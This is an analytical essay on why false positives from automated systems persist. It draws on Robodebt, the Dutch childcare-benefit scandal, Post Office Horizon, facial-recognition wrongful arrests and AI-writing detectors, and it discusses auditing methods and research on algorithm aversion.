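Justice Bernard Murphy said in a 2021 Federal Court ruling, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to drop or refund the debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after a royal commission had uncovered what officials knew, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

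### The Dutch childcare benefit

The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal involved a machine-learning model that the tax authority used from 2013. The model was trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications. It gave each new application a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one of the model's inputs was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and that the officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

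A high score led the authority to examine a family, but the way it interpreted the law was what ruined people. A parent who could not show that she had paid her full share of a year's childcare costs lost her whole entitlement for that year, so someone who could not account for €200 might have to repay €10,000. The authority also refused payment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. By 2025 the Dutch government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

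The model played no part in the harm to many of these families. In the case that exposed the scandal, officials suspected one childminding agency of fraud, without an algorithm having flagged it, and in 2014 stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it. In other cases, the model sent more families into a process that already treated minor errors as fraud.

Amnesty argues that the tax authority also had a financial motive, since it had to show that its campaign against fraud recovered enough money to justify the cost. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry also criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts in its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and the government resigned the following month. With so many institutions at fault, parents struggled to find one that would accept responsibility for their cases.

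### Fixed rules and learned models

An accountant could have explained Robodebt's arithmetic in a few lines, but the department gave the result as much authority as Dutch officials gave a score they could not interpret. Michigan gave its rules even more authority, because a Dutch official at least examined the high-scoring application. The difficulty of understanding learned models therefore cannot be the whole reason false positives become final. Replacing a complicated model with a simple formula would not help someone who has ten days to answer a letter she never saw.

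Opacity still does harm. Critics of Robodebt could prove its method wrong with simple division, but a Dutch parent with a high risk score had no comparable way to test it. Fixed rules can also be opaque if an agency doesn't disclose them, and many Australians who received debt notices didn't know that the department had averaged their income. Both kinds of opacity make mistaken decisions harder to challenge, but the agency can end the second kind at any time by explaining what it did.

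### "The computer is always right"

A change in the law moved the burden of proof in English criminal courts onto the accused. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti summarised the old test as requiring proof that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it was operating properly at the relevant times, and that any faults had not affected the output.

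In 1995, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted on replacing this rule. The Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, supported the change. Its criminal law division called section 69 "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*. The Law Gazette reports that the commission recommended repeal in 1997 and that it took effect in 2000. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises this as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

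At about the same time, the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon was ordinary software, not a classifier, but the Post Office treated the shortfalls it displayed as proof of theft. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, the people who ran the branches, on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. That is more than 50 a year, compared with six a year before Horizon, according to Computer Weekly.

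Subpostmasters could not see the bugs that caused false shortfalls, so they had no evidence to rebut the presumption. Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal* identifies this as the problem in the trial of Seema Misra, who went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. Nine years later, in December 2019, a High Court judge found that errors in Horizon could have caused apparent shortfalls. Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

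It is hard to say how many of those convictions the presumption caused, because the new rule and the faulty software were introduced at about the same time, and Horizon would have produced false shortfalls under any law of evidence. BCS, the British professional body for computing, quotes the ministry as blaming deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence. But the presumption made those failures more damaging, because it left subpostmasters to prove that Horizon was faulty, which they could not do without the records.

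Older convictions suggest that section 69 was a weak safeguard. In the 1990s the Post Office also prosecuted people on the basis of Capture, an earlier accounting program. Patricia Owen, who used Capture, was convicted in 1998, while section 69 was still in force. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reports that her case and two others over pre-Horizon software have gone to the Court of Appeal, and that the body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice is examining about 30 more. If these convictions were wrong, section 69's requirement to prove that the computer worked did not prevent them.

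Ministers accept that the presumption is a problem but have not abolished it. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, agreed in February 2026 that it can be an "enormous obstacle for defendants", as Parallel Parliament records. But she feared that restoring section 69 could bring the criminal courts to a standstill, because it would cover text messages, emails and vehicle-licensing printouts as well as complex accounting software. She was more sympathetic to a narrower rule for convictions that rest solely or mainly on computer evidence.

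Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, doubted that stricter rules would do so much damage. In March he cited a letter from the minister, which said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He told the Lords that neither country's criminal courts had ground to a halt, according to the debate published by Parallel Parliament. The minister was worried about ordinary text messages, and his comparison would be stronger if it showed how those countries treat them.

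Baroness Chakrabarti then withdrew her amendment to abolish the presumption, and the bill became the Victims and Courts Act on 8 May 2026, according to UK Parliament. Reform now depends mainly on the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Lord Arbuthnot had got the impression at a meeting that the minister preferred this route, but he pointed out that it leaves the presumption in place.

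Even the old section 69 would not have handled classifiers well. A face recognition system returns some false matches even when it works as intended, so proof that the computer was working would be only weak evidence that a particular match was correct. Probable Futures, a research project that responded to the ministry's call for evidence, proposes a rule better suited to such systems. The prosecution would have to prove reliability, and the level of scrutiny would depend on the type of technology, with complex probabilistic systems in their own tier.

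### Trust or convenience

An institution that trusted its system would have little to fear from a test. It would investigate serious warnings and appeal against a ruling it thought was wrong. But if the institution just found its system convenient, it would avoid any inquiry that might force it to stop using the system.

Officials in Australia mostly did the second. The royal commission's 2023 report shows that lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet the next year said no new legislation was needed. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, which avoided the risk of a more authoritative ruling against the whole scheme. In 2018 an outside law firm sent draft advice that the method was unlawful, and officials never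 asked for a final version. The scheme ran until November 2019.

Those lawyers were writing about legality, but their objection was also factual, because an annual average does not show what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. Officials who read the advice could not have kept believing the debts were reliable unless they had an answer to that objection. The commission found that officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman when he investigated.

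Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the Dutch benefits department, also warned the department in March 2017 that it had wronged the families who used the childminding agency and should compensate them. That August the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of the families and recommended compensation too. The department set Palmen's memo aside, and parliament did not see it until 2020. Her warning was more about the conduct of officials than the accuracy of the risk model, so the department's response is better evidence that it was unwilling to correct mistakes than that it acted in bad faith about the algorithm.

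There is less evidence from Michigan, and most of it is complaints from outside the agency. Claimants and a trade union sued over the automatic findings in April 2015, and the agency stopped making them that September. The timing fits the incentive account, because the lawsuit gave the agency a stronger reason to avoid mistakes. It also fits a more innocent explanation, that managers did not realise how bad the system was until somebody made them look.

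In July 2013 the Post Office's lawyers received a much more specific warning from a barrister, Simon Clarke, who advised them that an expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office did not give that advice to the people already convicted, who obtained it only in 2020, during their appeals. An organisation that still believed in Horizon could have disclosed the advice and argued that the bugs made no difference.

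All this evidence calls for some caution, because large organisations often produce memos predicting disaster, and nobody holds an inquiry into the ones that prove wrong. People within an institution also know different things. A minister may sincerely trust a scheme because a nervous official has removed the bad news from a briefing, so incentives and sincere belief can both be at work in the same institution.

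The Post Office also had a reason besides money to keep fighting individual claims. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, told the Lords in March 2026 that it had spent more than £100 million of public money defending Horizon, according to Parallel Parliament. Settling early would surely have cost less in legal fees. But admitting that Horizon could show a shortfall that didn't exist would have cast doubt on hundreds of convictions at once. Institutions that have acted on many flags face the same difficulty, because once they admit one error, everyone else they flagged has a reason to ask about their own case.

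Automation bias explains better than incentives do why somebody first accepts a false positive. The students in the flight experiments gained nothing by following wrong advice, and a detective who arrests the wrong man may end up with a collapsed case and a lawsuit. Automation bias explains much less about why an institution carries on after it has read the contrary evidence and taken legal advice on it.

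The Post Office's conduct over Capture has departed from its chairman's stated view. In January 2026 the chairman, Nigel Railton, told MPs that legislation should overturn the Capture convictions all together. By May the Post Office was contesting all three pre-Horizon appeals. Railton says it must follow the rules of the courts and its legal duties as the original prosecutor. Lord Arbuthnot, who sits on the board that advises on compensation, calls that explanation unconvincing.

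## Third view: the errors are hard to see after deployment

In 2013 the Post Office received a barrister's written warning about how it was using Horizon evidence. An institution that acts on flags may never receive such a warning, and its ordinary work may not reveal which flags were wrong. On this view, false positives persist because nobody sees them. Even a manager who distrusts the software and wants to correct its mistakes may find none in the files.

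How easily a false positive can be discovered depends on what happens after the flag. When police in Perth stopped a passer-by because of a false alert, they discovered the mistake within minutes by talking to the person. When a bank refuses a loan because a classifier flagged the applicant as likely to default, no one can find out whether she would have repaid it. Banning an account or rejecting a manuscript is more like refusing the loan.

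### Outcomes that nobody observes

A bank might receive 1,000 loan applications, refuse the 200 that its classifier flags, and lend to the other 800. If 40 of those borrowers default, the bank knows that its classifier missed 40 bad risks. But it can't tell how many of the 200 people it refused would have repaid, because its accounts would look the same whether the number was 10 or 190.

Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their main example, bail, a judge who releases a defendant finds out whether he returns to court, but a judge who jails him never learns whether he would have. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, traces the problem to the data, because anyone evaluating a decision process has to use records that the same process produced.

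Selective labels hide false positives more than false negatives. The bank can count its 40 defaults but not the good customers it turned away, so a manager who wants fewer visible mistakes will lower the threshold and refuse more people. The same can happen on an online platform, where victims complain if the classifier misses an abuser, while a user it wrongly bans disappears from the platform.

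Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial way round the problem. Courts often assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. If a judge releases 90% of defendants, researchers can see how those 90% behaved. They can then use an algorithm to choose which of the riskiest to detain if the release rate were cut to 80%, and compare the results with those of a judge who released 80%. The method depends on differences between human decision-makers, so a bank that refuses everyone its classifier flags can't use it.

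When a flag leads to a search, some false positives come to light, but the offences a classifier misses can stay hidden. *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety* studies crime prediction using police records that separate the drivers officers searched from those they didn't. An officer who searches a flagged driver's car and finds nothing learns that the flag was wrong. An offence by a driver nobody searched stays hidden, which can make a classifier look much better than it is.

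### How extra scrutiny confirms a flag

A hypothetical benefits agency has 2,000 claimants and a classifier that flags half of them at random. In each half, 200 people have made a mistake on their forms. Investigators check every flagged file and find 160 of the mistakes. They check only one in 20 of the other files and find 8. The agency's records show mistakes for 16% of the flagged claimants and 0.8% of the rest, so the flagged claimants appear to be 20 times as risky.

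An analyst could expose the illusion by dividing the number of mistakes by the number of files checked, which gives 16% in both groups. This requires a record of which files the investigators opened.

If the agency then retrains the classifier on these results, the new version will rate people like those it flagged before as riskier. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), by Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues, models such a loop as an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back, and patrol the neighbourhood of that colour. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. When one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime to find, eventually almost all the balls are that neighbourhood's colour, and the police send almost every patrol there.

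In this model, crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. The proposed remedy is to give less weight to crimes found in places the police were already likely to visit. Real police forces have other information and don't allocate patrols by drawing balls, so the model shows how a loop can run away but doesn't measure how often this happens.

More data of the same kind may not help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that, contrary to common belief, extra information can make a prediction worse. If an algorithm learns from arrests, adding data on where people live can make it worse at predicting crime, because arrests depend partly on where police patrol. For medical diagnoses, *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* similarly argues that records alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is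 real or comes from biased labels, and that finding out may take a dedicated experiment.

### Accuracy before and after launch

A maker's test results measure how often a system errs on the images or documents in the test. Suppose face recognition software returns a false match in one search in 1,000 when the photographs are clear portraits, and in one in 20 when they are blurred stills. A test with nine portraits for every still gives an average false match rate of about 0.6%. Detectives who use the same software only on stills will get false matches in 5% of their searches.

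The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that modern systems make errors about once in 1,000 attempts in NIST's evaluations, depending on conditions, but that accuracy is much lower and harder to measure with surveillance images. Police in St. Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin for assault after a face recognition search using a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. He spent 17 months in jail and took two years to clear his name.

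A detective who runs a search with a poor photograph sees a name and a score, just as he would with a good one. Unless somebody later records whether the result was right, the force can judge the system only by the maker's error rate, which does not rise as the pictures get worse.

### Cases that close without an answer

People who know that a flag is wrong often have good reasons not to contest it. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience. A prospective client emailed her to say that several detectors had flagged her writing sample as AI-generated. McGraw replied that she had written it herself, but didn't pursue the matter because the job was minor. The client says she chose another writer for experience and fit, while McGraw thinks she lost the job because of the flags. Either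 way, the client never had to find out whether the detectors were right.

Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld, told NPR that suspect submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". That protects writers' reputations, but writers who receive an ordinary rejection don't know their work was flagged and so can't dispute it. An editor who followed this advice while using a bad detector would therefore hear few complaints about it.

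Criminal courts close cases in a similar way. The US Supreme Court noted in *Missouri v. Frye* (2012) that guilty pleas produced 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state ones. Most defendants who plead guilty are presumably guilty, but an innocent person may plead guilty to avoid a worse charge. Jo Hamilton, a subpostmistress in Hampshire, admitted false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of theft. For more than a decade the official record showed a successful prosecution based on Horizon's figures, until the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

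This can make an institution's recorded error rate much lower than the true one. If an agency wrongly demands money from 200 of 1,000 people, 150 of the 200 may pay because a dispute would cost them more than the debt. If the other 50 object and the agency cancels 40 of the demands, its managers will see a recorded error rate of 4% when the true rate is 20%.

### Corroboration from the same face

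Police who follow the rules and look for corroboration can still confirm a false match. *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (Wessler, 2024) quotes the International Association of Chiefs of Police, which calls a search result "a strong clue, and nothing more". To corroborate a result, officers show an eyewitness a photograph of the software's candidate alongside photographs of five other people, known as fillers, and the witness picks out the candidate.

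The software and the witness are both responding to the same likeness, so the witness's identification is not a second source of evidence. Officers also choose line-up fillers who look like the candidate. Nobody selects them for their resemblance to the culprit, according to the ACLU's complaint in the Dillon case, which Reason quotes in *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. An innocent candidate is therefore likely to be the closest match in the line-up to the face the witness remembers.

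A calculation with odds shows how much this matters. Odds of 1 to 1 mean a 50% chance. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the man is guilty divided by its probability if he is innocent:

odds after line-up = odds after face match × P(witness picks him | guilty and matched) / P(witness picks him | innocent and matched)

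The word "matched" matters most in the denominator of the likelihood ratio. If the odds after the face match are even, suppose a witness picks the real culprit 60% of the time. In a fair line-up of six innocent people, witnesses might pick somebody 30% of the time, which gives each person a 5% chance of being picked. A detective who uses that 5% gets a likelihood ratio of 60/5, or 12, which raises the odds to 12 to 1 and makes him 92% sure that the suspect is the culprit.

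But this man is in the line-up because he resembles the culprit. If witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, the ratio is only 60/40, or 1.5, and the chance that he is guilty is 60%. The detective thinks the risk of having the wrong man is 8%, but it is 40%. The 40% pick rate is an assumption, though Argueta and colleagues found that witnesses make more mistakes when the search used a larger database, which supports the direction of the effect.

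A second witness makes the detective's mistake worse. The detective multiplies by 12 again and gets odds of 144 to 1, or more than 99% certainty. Using 1.5 both times instead gives odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69%, and even that is too high if the same features mislead both witnesses.

Corroboration is useful when it doesn't depend on the suspect's face. Jacksonville investigators were looking for a man who had sold a stolen car in a grocery store car park, and the software returned Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". According to Reason, the only other investigative technique anyone has identified was a photo line-up shown to the buyer and the buyer's brother. Richardson lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, and time cards showed that he was at work during the sale. If a guilty man had a 1% chance of having such a time card and an innocent man had a 50% chance, the card would divide the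 odds of guilt by 50. Odds of 2.25 to 1 in favour of guilt would fall to about a 4% chance of guilt.

Police kept Richardson in custody for 86 days before prosecutors dropped the charges. He lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office says it is wrong to assume that face recognition was the deciding factor in his arrest.

Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests in which a face search tainted a line-up, out of the 14 known to the ACLU in April 2026. Three were in Detroit, where police obtained warrants for Porcha Woodruff, Michael Oliver and Robert Williams using only a false match and a witness's choice, according to Wessler. After the third case became public, the city's police chief accepted that going straight from a search to a line-up could taint the line-up. Detroit police may no longer request an arrest warrant based only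 on a match and a line-up, and Indiana has enacted a similar rule. Such a rule protects people from false matches better than a general instruction to corroborate a match, which an officer can satisfy with a line-up.

### When nobody can establish who wrote a text

Richardson had time cards as evidence, but a writer accused of using AI has to prove that she didn't use it, usually when she was working alone. Drafts make her account more believable, but someone could also produce them by retyping a chatbot's work in stages. Columbia Journalism Review quotes a critic of Pangram, one of the leading detectors, who calls this position "guilty until proven human". The magazine also notes that Anthropic's Claude now adds a watermark to its text. The watermark can help show that a text came from Claude, but its absence can't clear a writer, who might have used another model.

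Early detectors made many mistakes that researchers could prove. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as machine-written, but very few essays by American schoolchildren. In late 2022, the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from her own 2019 book, and one detector labeled a passage machine-written with 98.7% confidence, according to NPR.

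The best current detectors do far better than earlier ones when tested on text known to be written by people. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, examined nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme and measured false positives on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT was in general use. GPTZero, counting only its high-confidence "AI" label, wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of those applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. Unlike Liang and colleagues, they found no sign that international applicants or people who had taken English tests faced more false positives.

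Other recent tests had similar results. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram labelled one of 5,000 human-written abstracts as AI-generated, a rate of 0.02%. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026). But 200 texts is a small sample, and a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts on average would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

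Liang and colleagues' 61% is badly out of date as an error rate for today's leading detectors, but the new figures hold only for particular settings. Isley and colleagues found that counting GPTZero's "mixed" label as AI use, and accepting lower-confidence results, raised the false positive rate per essay about tenfold. A university that punishes students for "mixed" results can't rely on the false positive rate for high-confidence results.

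Researchers also need texts that they know people wrote, and these are easiest to find among older writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) restricts its main measurement of false positives to 9,687 English documents that its researchers trust to be human-written. For newer writing, they had to use another detector, Pangram, as the standard. A detector called Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human. Nobody knows whether Carbon wrongly flagged these articles, about four in all, or Pangram missed them. The 812 also exclude any article that both detectors would wrongly flag.

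Error rates on old texts may be too high or too low for new ones. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that many detectors measure how predictable a passage is to a language model, and that text from a model's own training data is unusually predictable to it. This could explain the result for Shane's book, and it would make tests on published work overstate the risk for new writing. The tests could also understate the risk, because people who read a lot of machine-written prose may start to write like it. McGraw, by contrast, has given up her em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping to look human.

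The language models producing the text also change. *Large Language Model Turnover* found that Pangram missed up to four in five abstracts rewritten by one model, Muse Glimmer, but far fewer of those rewritten by some other models. If a detector's maker retrains it to catch the newest models, somebody has to measure its false positives again.

### Several detectors and one style

McGraw's client used more than one detector, but this helps only if the detectors make different mistakes. In Liang and colleagues' test, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays, or 20%. Their average false-positive rate was 61%, so if their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged at most about 3% of the essays. As with the face match and the line-up, agreement is weaker evidence when the errors have a common cause.

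Today's detectors also share some tendencies. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that scores from both Pangram and GPTZero rise with the proportion of long words and academic vocabulary in a text, with correlations of around 0.3. The collection included AI-altered versions, and AI tends to write that way, so the correlations may only reflect correct detection. But if a person naturally writes in that style, a second detector could still make the same mistake as the first.

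Disagreement between detectors is more informative. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human and 500 that it had labelled AI. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled AI and GPTZero labelled human. Unless the detectors drew the line between human and AI writing in different places, at least one of them was wrong each time, but the comparison can't show which.

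Musicians have the same problem, with even less evidence to go on. VICE, citing Digital Music News, reports that detectors such as SubmitHub and ACRCloud have flagged human-made songs as AI-generated, and that electronic music is affected most. Some of the flagged tracks date from the 1980s, so the mistake is obvious. An unknown artist with a new synthesiser track can't point to an old release date, and some platforms ban AI-generated music altogether. VICE gives no error rates, so its report doesn't show how common these false positives are.

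### Rite Aid

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in some of its American stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. Because of bad matches, staff confronted innocent customers, told some to leave, and searched an 11-year-old girl, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, filed a complaint against Rite Aid in December 2023. It alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had added poor-quality photographs to it, and had no working procedure for tracking false matches or what staff did about them. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single person in over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle. Anyone who looked at those alerts together could have seen that most were false, even without identifying the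 customers. A weekly count of alerts per photograph would have exposed the problem.

The commission also found that false alerts were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. A store manager could not have seen that pattern, because it appears only when somebody compares many stores.

Rite Aid settled the case and accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition in its stores. It disagreed with the allegations and said they concerned a pilot that it had run in a limited number of stores and ended more than three years earlier. No court tested the commission's account. If the account is right, Rite Aid did not see the errors mainly because it had not arranged for anyone to check for them.

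### Why the known cases give no error rate

Newspapers and campaigners fill some of the gap, but their lists cannot replace a company's or police force's own records. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026, and the ACLU counted 14 a month later. According to Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025), The Washington Post had found eight by January 2025 and thought they were "probably a small sample of the problem", since most police departments don't have to disclose their use of the technology.

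Calculating an error rate requires a complete count of the errors and a count of the decisions they came from. New York police made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If 1% of those people were innocent, there were about 29 wrongful arrests in one city, roughly twice the ACLU's total for the whole country. The ACLU's list includes one New York arrest, from 2025. The police there may make very few mistakes, or the people they wrongly arrested may never have learned why the police suspected them.

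Dividing the 15 cases now on the list by the number of searches nationwide would give a misleadingly small error rate, because it would count every unreported mistake as a success.

### Auditing the flags that nobody disputed

An institution can measure its errors if it logs, for each search or screening, the input, the score, the threshold, what staff did next and how the case ended. The log should include searches that led to no arrest, since a list of arrests alone can't show how often the software returned the wrong person. It should record outcomes more specifically than "closed", which covers both a person who was guilty and one who gave up.

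The institution needs to check a random sample of flags, including ones nobody disputed, against independent evidence. Appeals reveal only errors that affected people who knew about the flag and had time to fight it.

Suppose an agency picks 400 of a year's flags at random and investigates each one properly. If 20 turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or about 0.02, so the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. If the agency raised 20,000 flags that year, probably between 600 and 1,400 of them were wrong. The investigation has identified only 20 of the people wrongly flagged, but the agency now knows it has to look for the others.

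The margin depends much more on the size of the sample than on the number of flags, so a sample of 400 would be nearly as precise for 200,000 flags. Comparing groups is harder. If only 40 of the 400 flags concern Black women, an error rate of 5% among them has a margin of about 7 points either way, which is too wide to reveal any but a very large disparity. An agency that suspects the kind of problem the commission alleged at Rite Aid would have to sample more flags from the groups at risk.

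An audit of flagged cases cannot measure how many cases the classifier missed. That requires a separate sample of people it did not flag. A lender faces an extra cost, because the only direct way to learn whether flagged applicants would repay is to lend to a few of them. A university cannot properly investigate 400 flagged essays if it cannot find out who wrote them. It could instead have students write essays under supervision and run those through the detector. This would measure the false positive rate on its own students' current writing, though people may write differently in an exam hall than at home.

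None of this explains why so few institutions try. Checking 400 flags for an hour each, at the earlier example's rate of $40 an hour, would cost $16,000. A small school might not have the money or know that it needs an audit. A state agency that collects tens of millions of dollars in penalties could easily afford one. If it doesn't do one, the incentive account explains its ignorance better than the difficulty of seeing the errors does. The same doubt applies to Florida's police face-search system. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* relays a Wired report that nobody audits the system for misuse.

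## Fourth view: the systems are mostly right, and distrust is as common as trust

An audit might also show that most flags are correct. In Perth, 283 of 292 live facial recognition alerts were correct, and the share was even higher for London's police. Many police forces and software suppliers think the other three views make too much of a few failures, and they can draw on 70 years of research in psychology. Supporters of this view say that people who follow a machine's advice usually decide better than they would have alone, and that people reject good advice at least as often as they accept bad advice. They say that when police arrest an innocent person after a false match, the cause is careless police work, which harmed innocent people long before facial recognition existed.

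People who hold this view accept that false positives happen but ask what would replace the systems. A detective without face recognition relies more on witnesses. According to the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to roughly seven in ten of the American convictions that DNA testing has overturned.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of statistical formulas, on questions such as who would violate parole. The formulas did better. Psychologists call a formula's forecast mechanical prediction and an expert's forecast clinical prediction, whatever the expert's profession.

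*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies comparing experts' predictions about human health and behaviour with mechanical ones. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. Experts are good at gathering information about a case but worse at combining it into a forecast, partly because they weigh the same fact differently from one case to the next.

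A reviewer has good reason to defer to a formula that is right more often than she is. Suppose a formula answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, a reviewer does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases, only the formula will be right in about 18, and only the reviewer in about 8. So when they disagree, the formula is right about 69% of the time. A reviewer who overrules it whenever they disagree gets 80% of cases right, instead of the 90% she would get by accepting all its answers.

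But Grove and colleagues compared ways of combining information, and a face search uses only photographs, not where the suspect lives or whether he was at work. Meehl himself gave an example of when to overrule a formula. If it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and you learn that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the prediction. Jalil Richardson's time cards, which showed him at work during the crime, were the same kind of evidence.

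A system can also have high average accuracy even when many of its flags are wrong. If 1% of essays are machine-written, the essay detector described earlier classifies 98.9% of all essays correctly, yet more than half of its flags are wrong. A program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate on the same essays. Most of the detector's accuracy comes from passing honest essays, which doesn't help a student it flags.

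### When people stop trusting an algorithm

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people would keep using a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes. In the first study, 361 participants played a business school admissions officer and forecast how well real past applicants had done. A model made forecasts from the same information. Some participants first went through 15 practice cases, in which they saw the true results alongside their own forecasts, the model's, or both. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more cases.

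Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The model's forecasts would have earned them an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own. Seeing the model's errors lowered participants' confidence in it from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale, but seeing their own larger errors did not significantly change their confidence in themselves.

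The same effect appeared when participants ranked American states by airline traffic, a task on which people made nearly twice as much error as the model. It also appeared when participants chose between the model and a stranger. Across all five studies, participants who saw both sets of practice forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better.

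### When people prefer an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice that he weighed 163 pounds, and guessed again. Half of them read that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

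weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way towards it, equivalent to changing a guess from 143 pounds to 152 when the advice was 163. Those who thought it came from people moved an average of 30% of the way. When Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the results of a similar experiment, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

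The two sets of findings are compatible, because Logg's participants did not see the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier studies who had not seen any results also preferred the model or were indifferent. People's preference also depends on whose judgement the algorithm is compared with. In another of Logg's experiments, 88% of people chose an algorithm's estimate over a stranger's, but only 66% chose it over their own. A group of 70 American national security professionals gave little weight to advice from algorithms or other people, which made their forecasts less accurate.

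These conditions differ from one institution to another. An officer who responds to live face alerts quickly learns which ones are wrong, as Dietvorst's participants did. A teacher with a flagged essay or a bank that refuses a loan may never find out that the system was wrong, which makes them more like the participants in Logg's experiments, who had no bad experience to make them cautious. People may therefore distrust algorithms least where false positives are hardest to see.

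### What newer studies add

Two large reviews suggest that people have no general preference for either AI or humans. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than a person and the task didn't call for personal treatment, but the average preference was fairly small, at 0.27 standard deviations. In all other cases they preferred a human, by 0.50 standard deviations. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 among consumers, which had almost disappeared in the most recent years. Consumers were more negative about AI in public safety than in business.

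Preferences can also depend on which side of a decision someone is on. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of a recruiter who sees ranking CVs as an impersonal task that AI does well, while the applicants see their applications as highly personal. So even if a survey shows that the public distrusts AI, the officials who use it may not.

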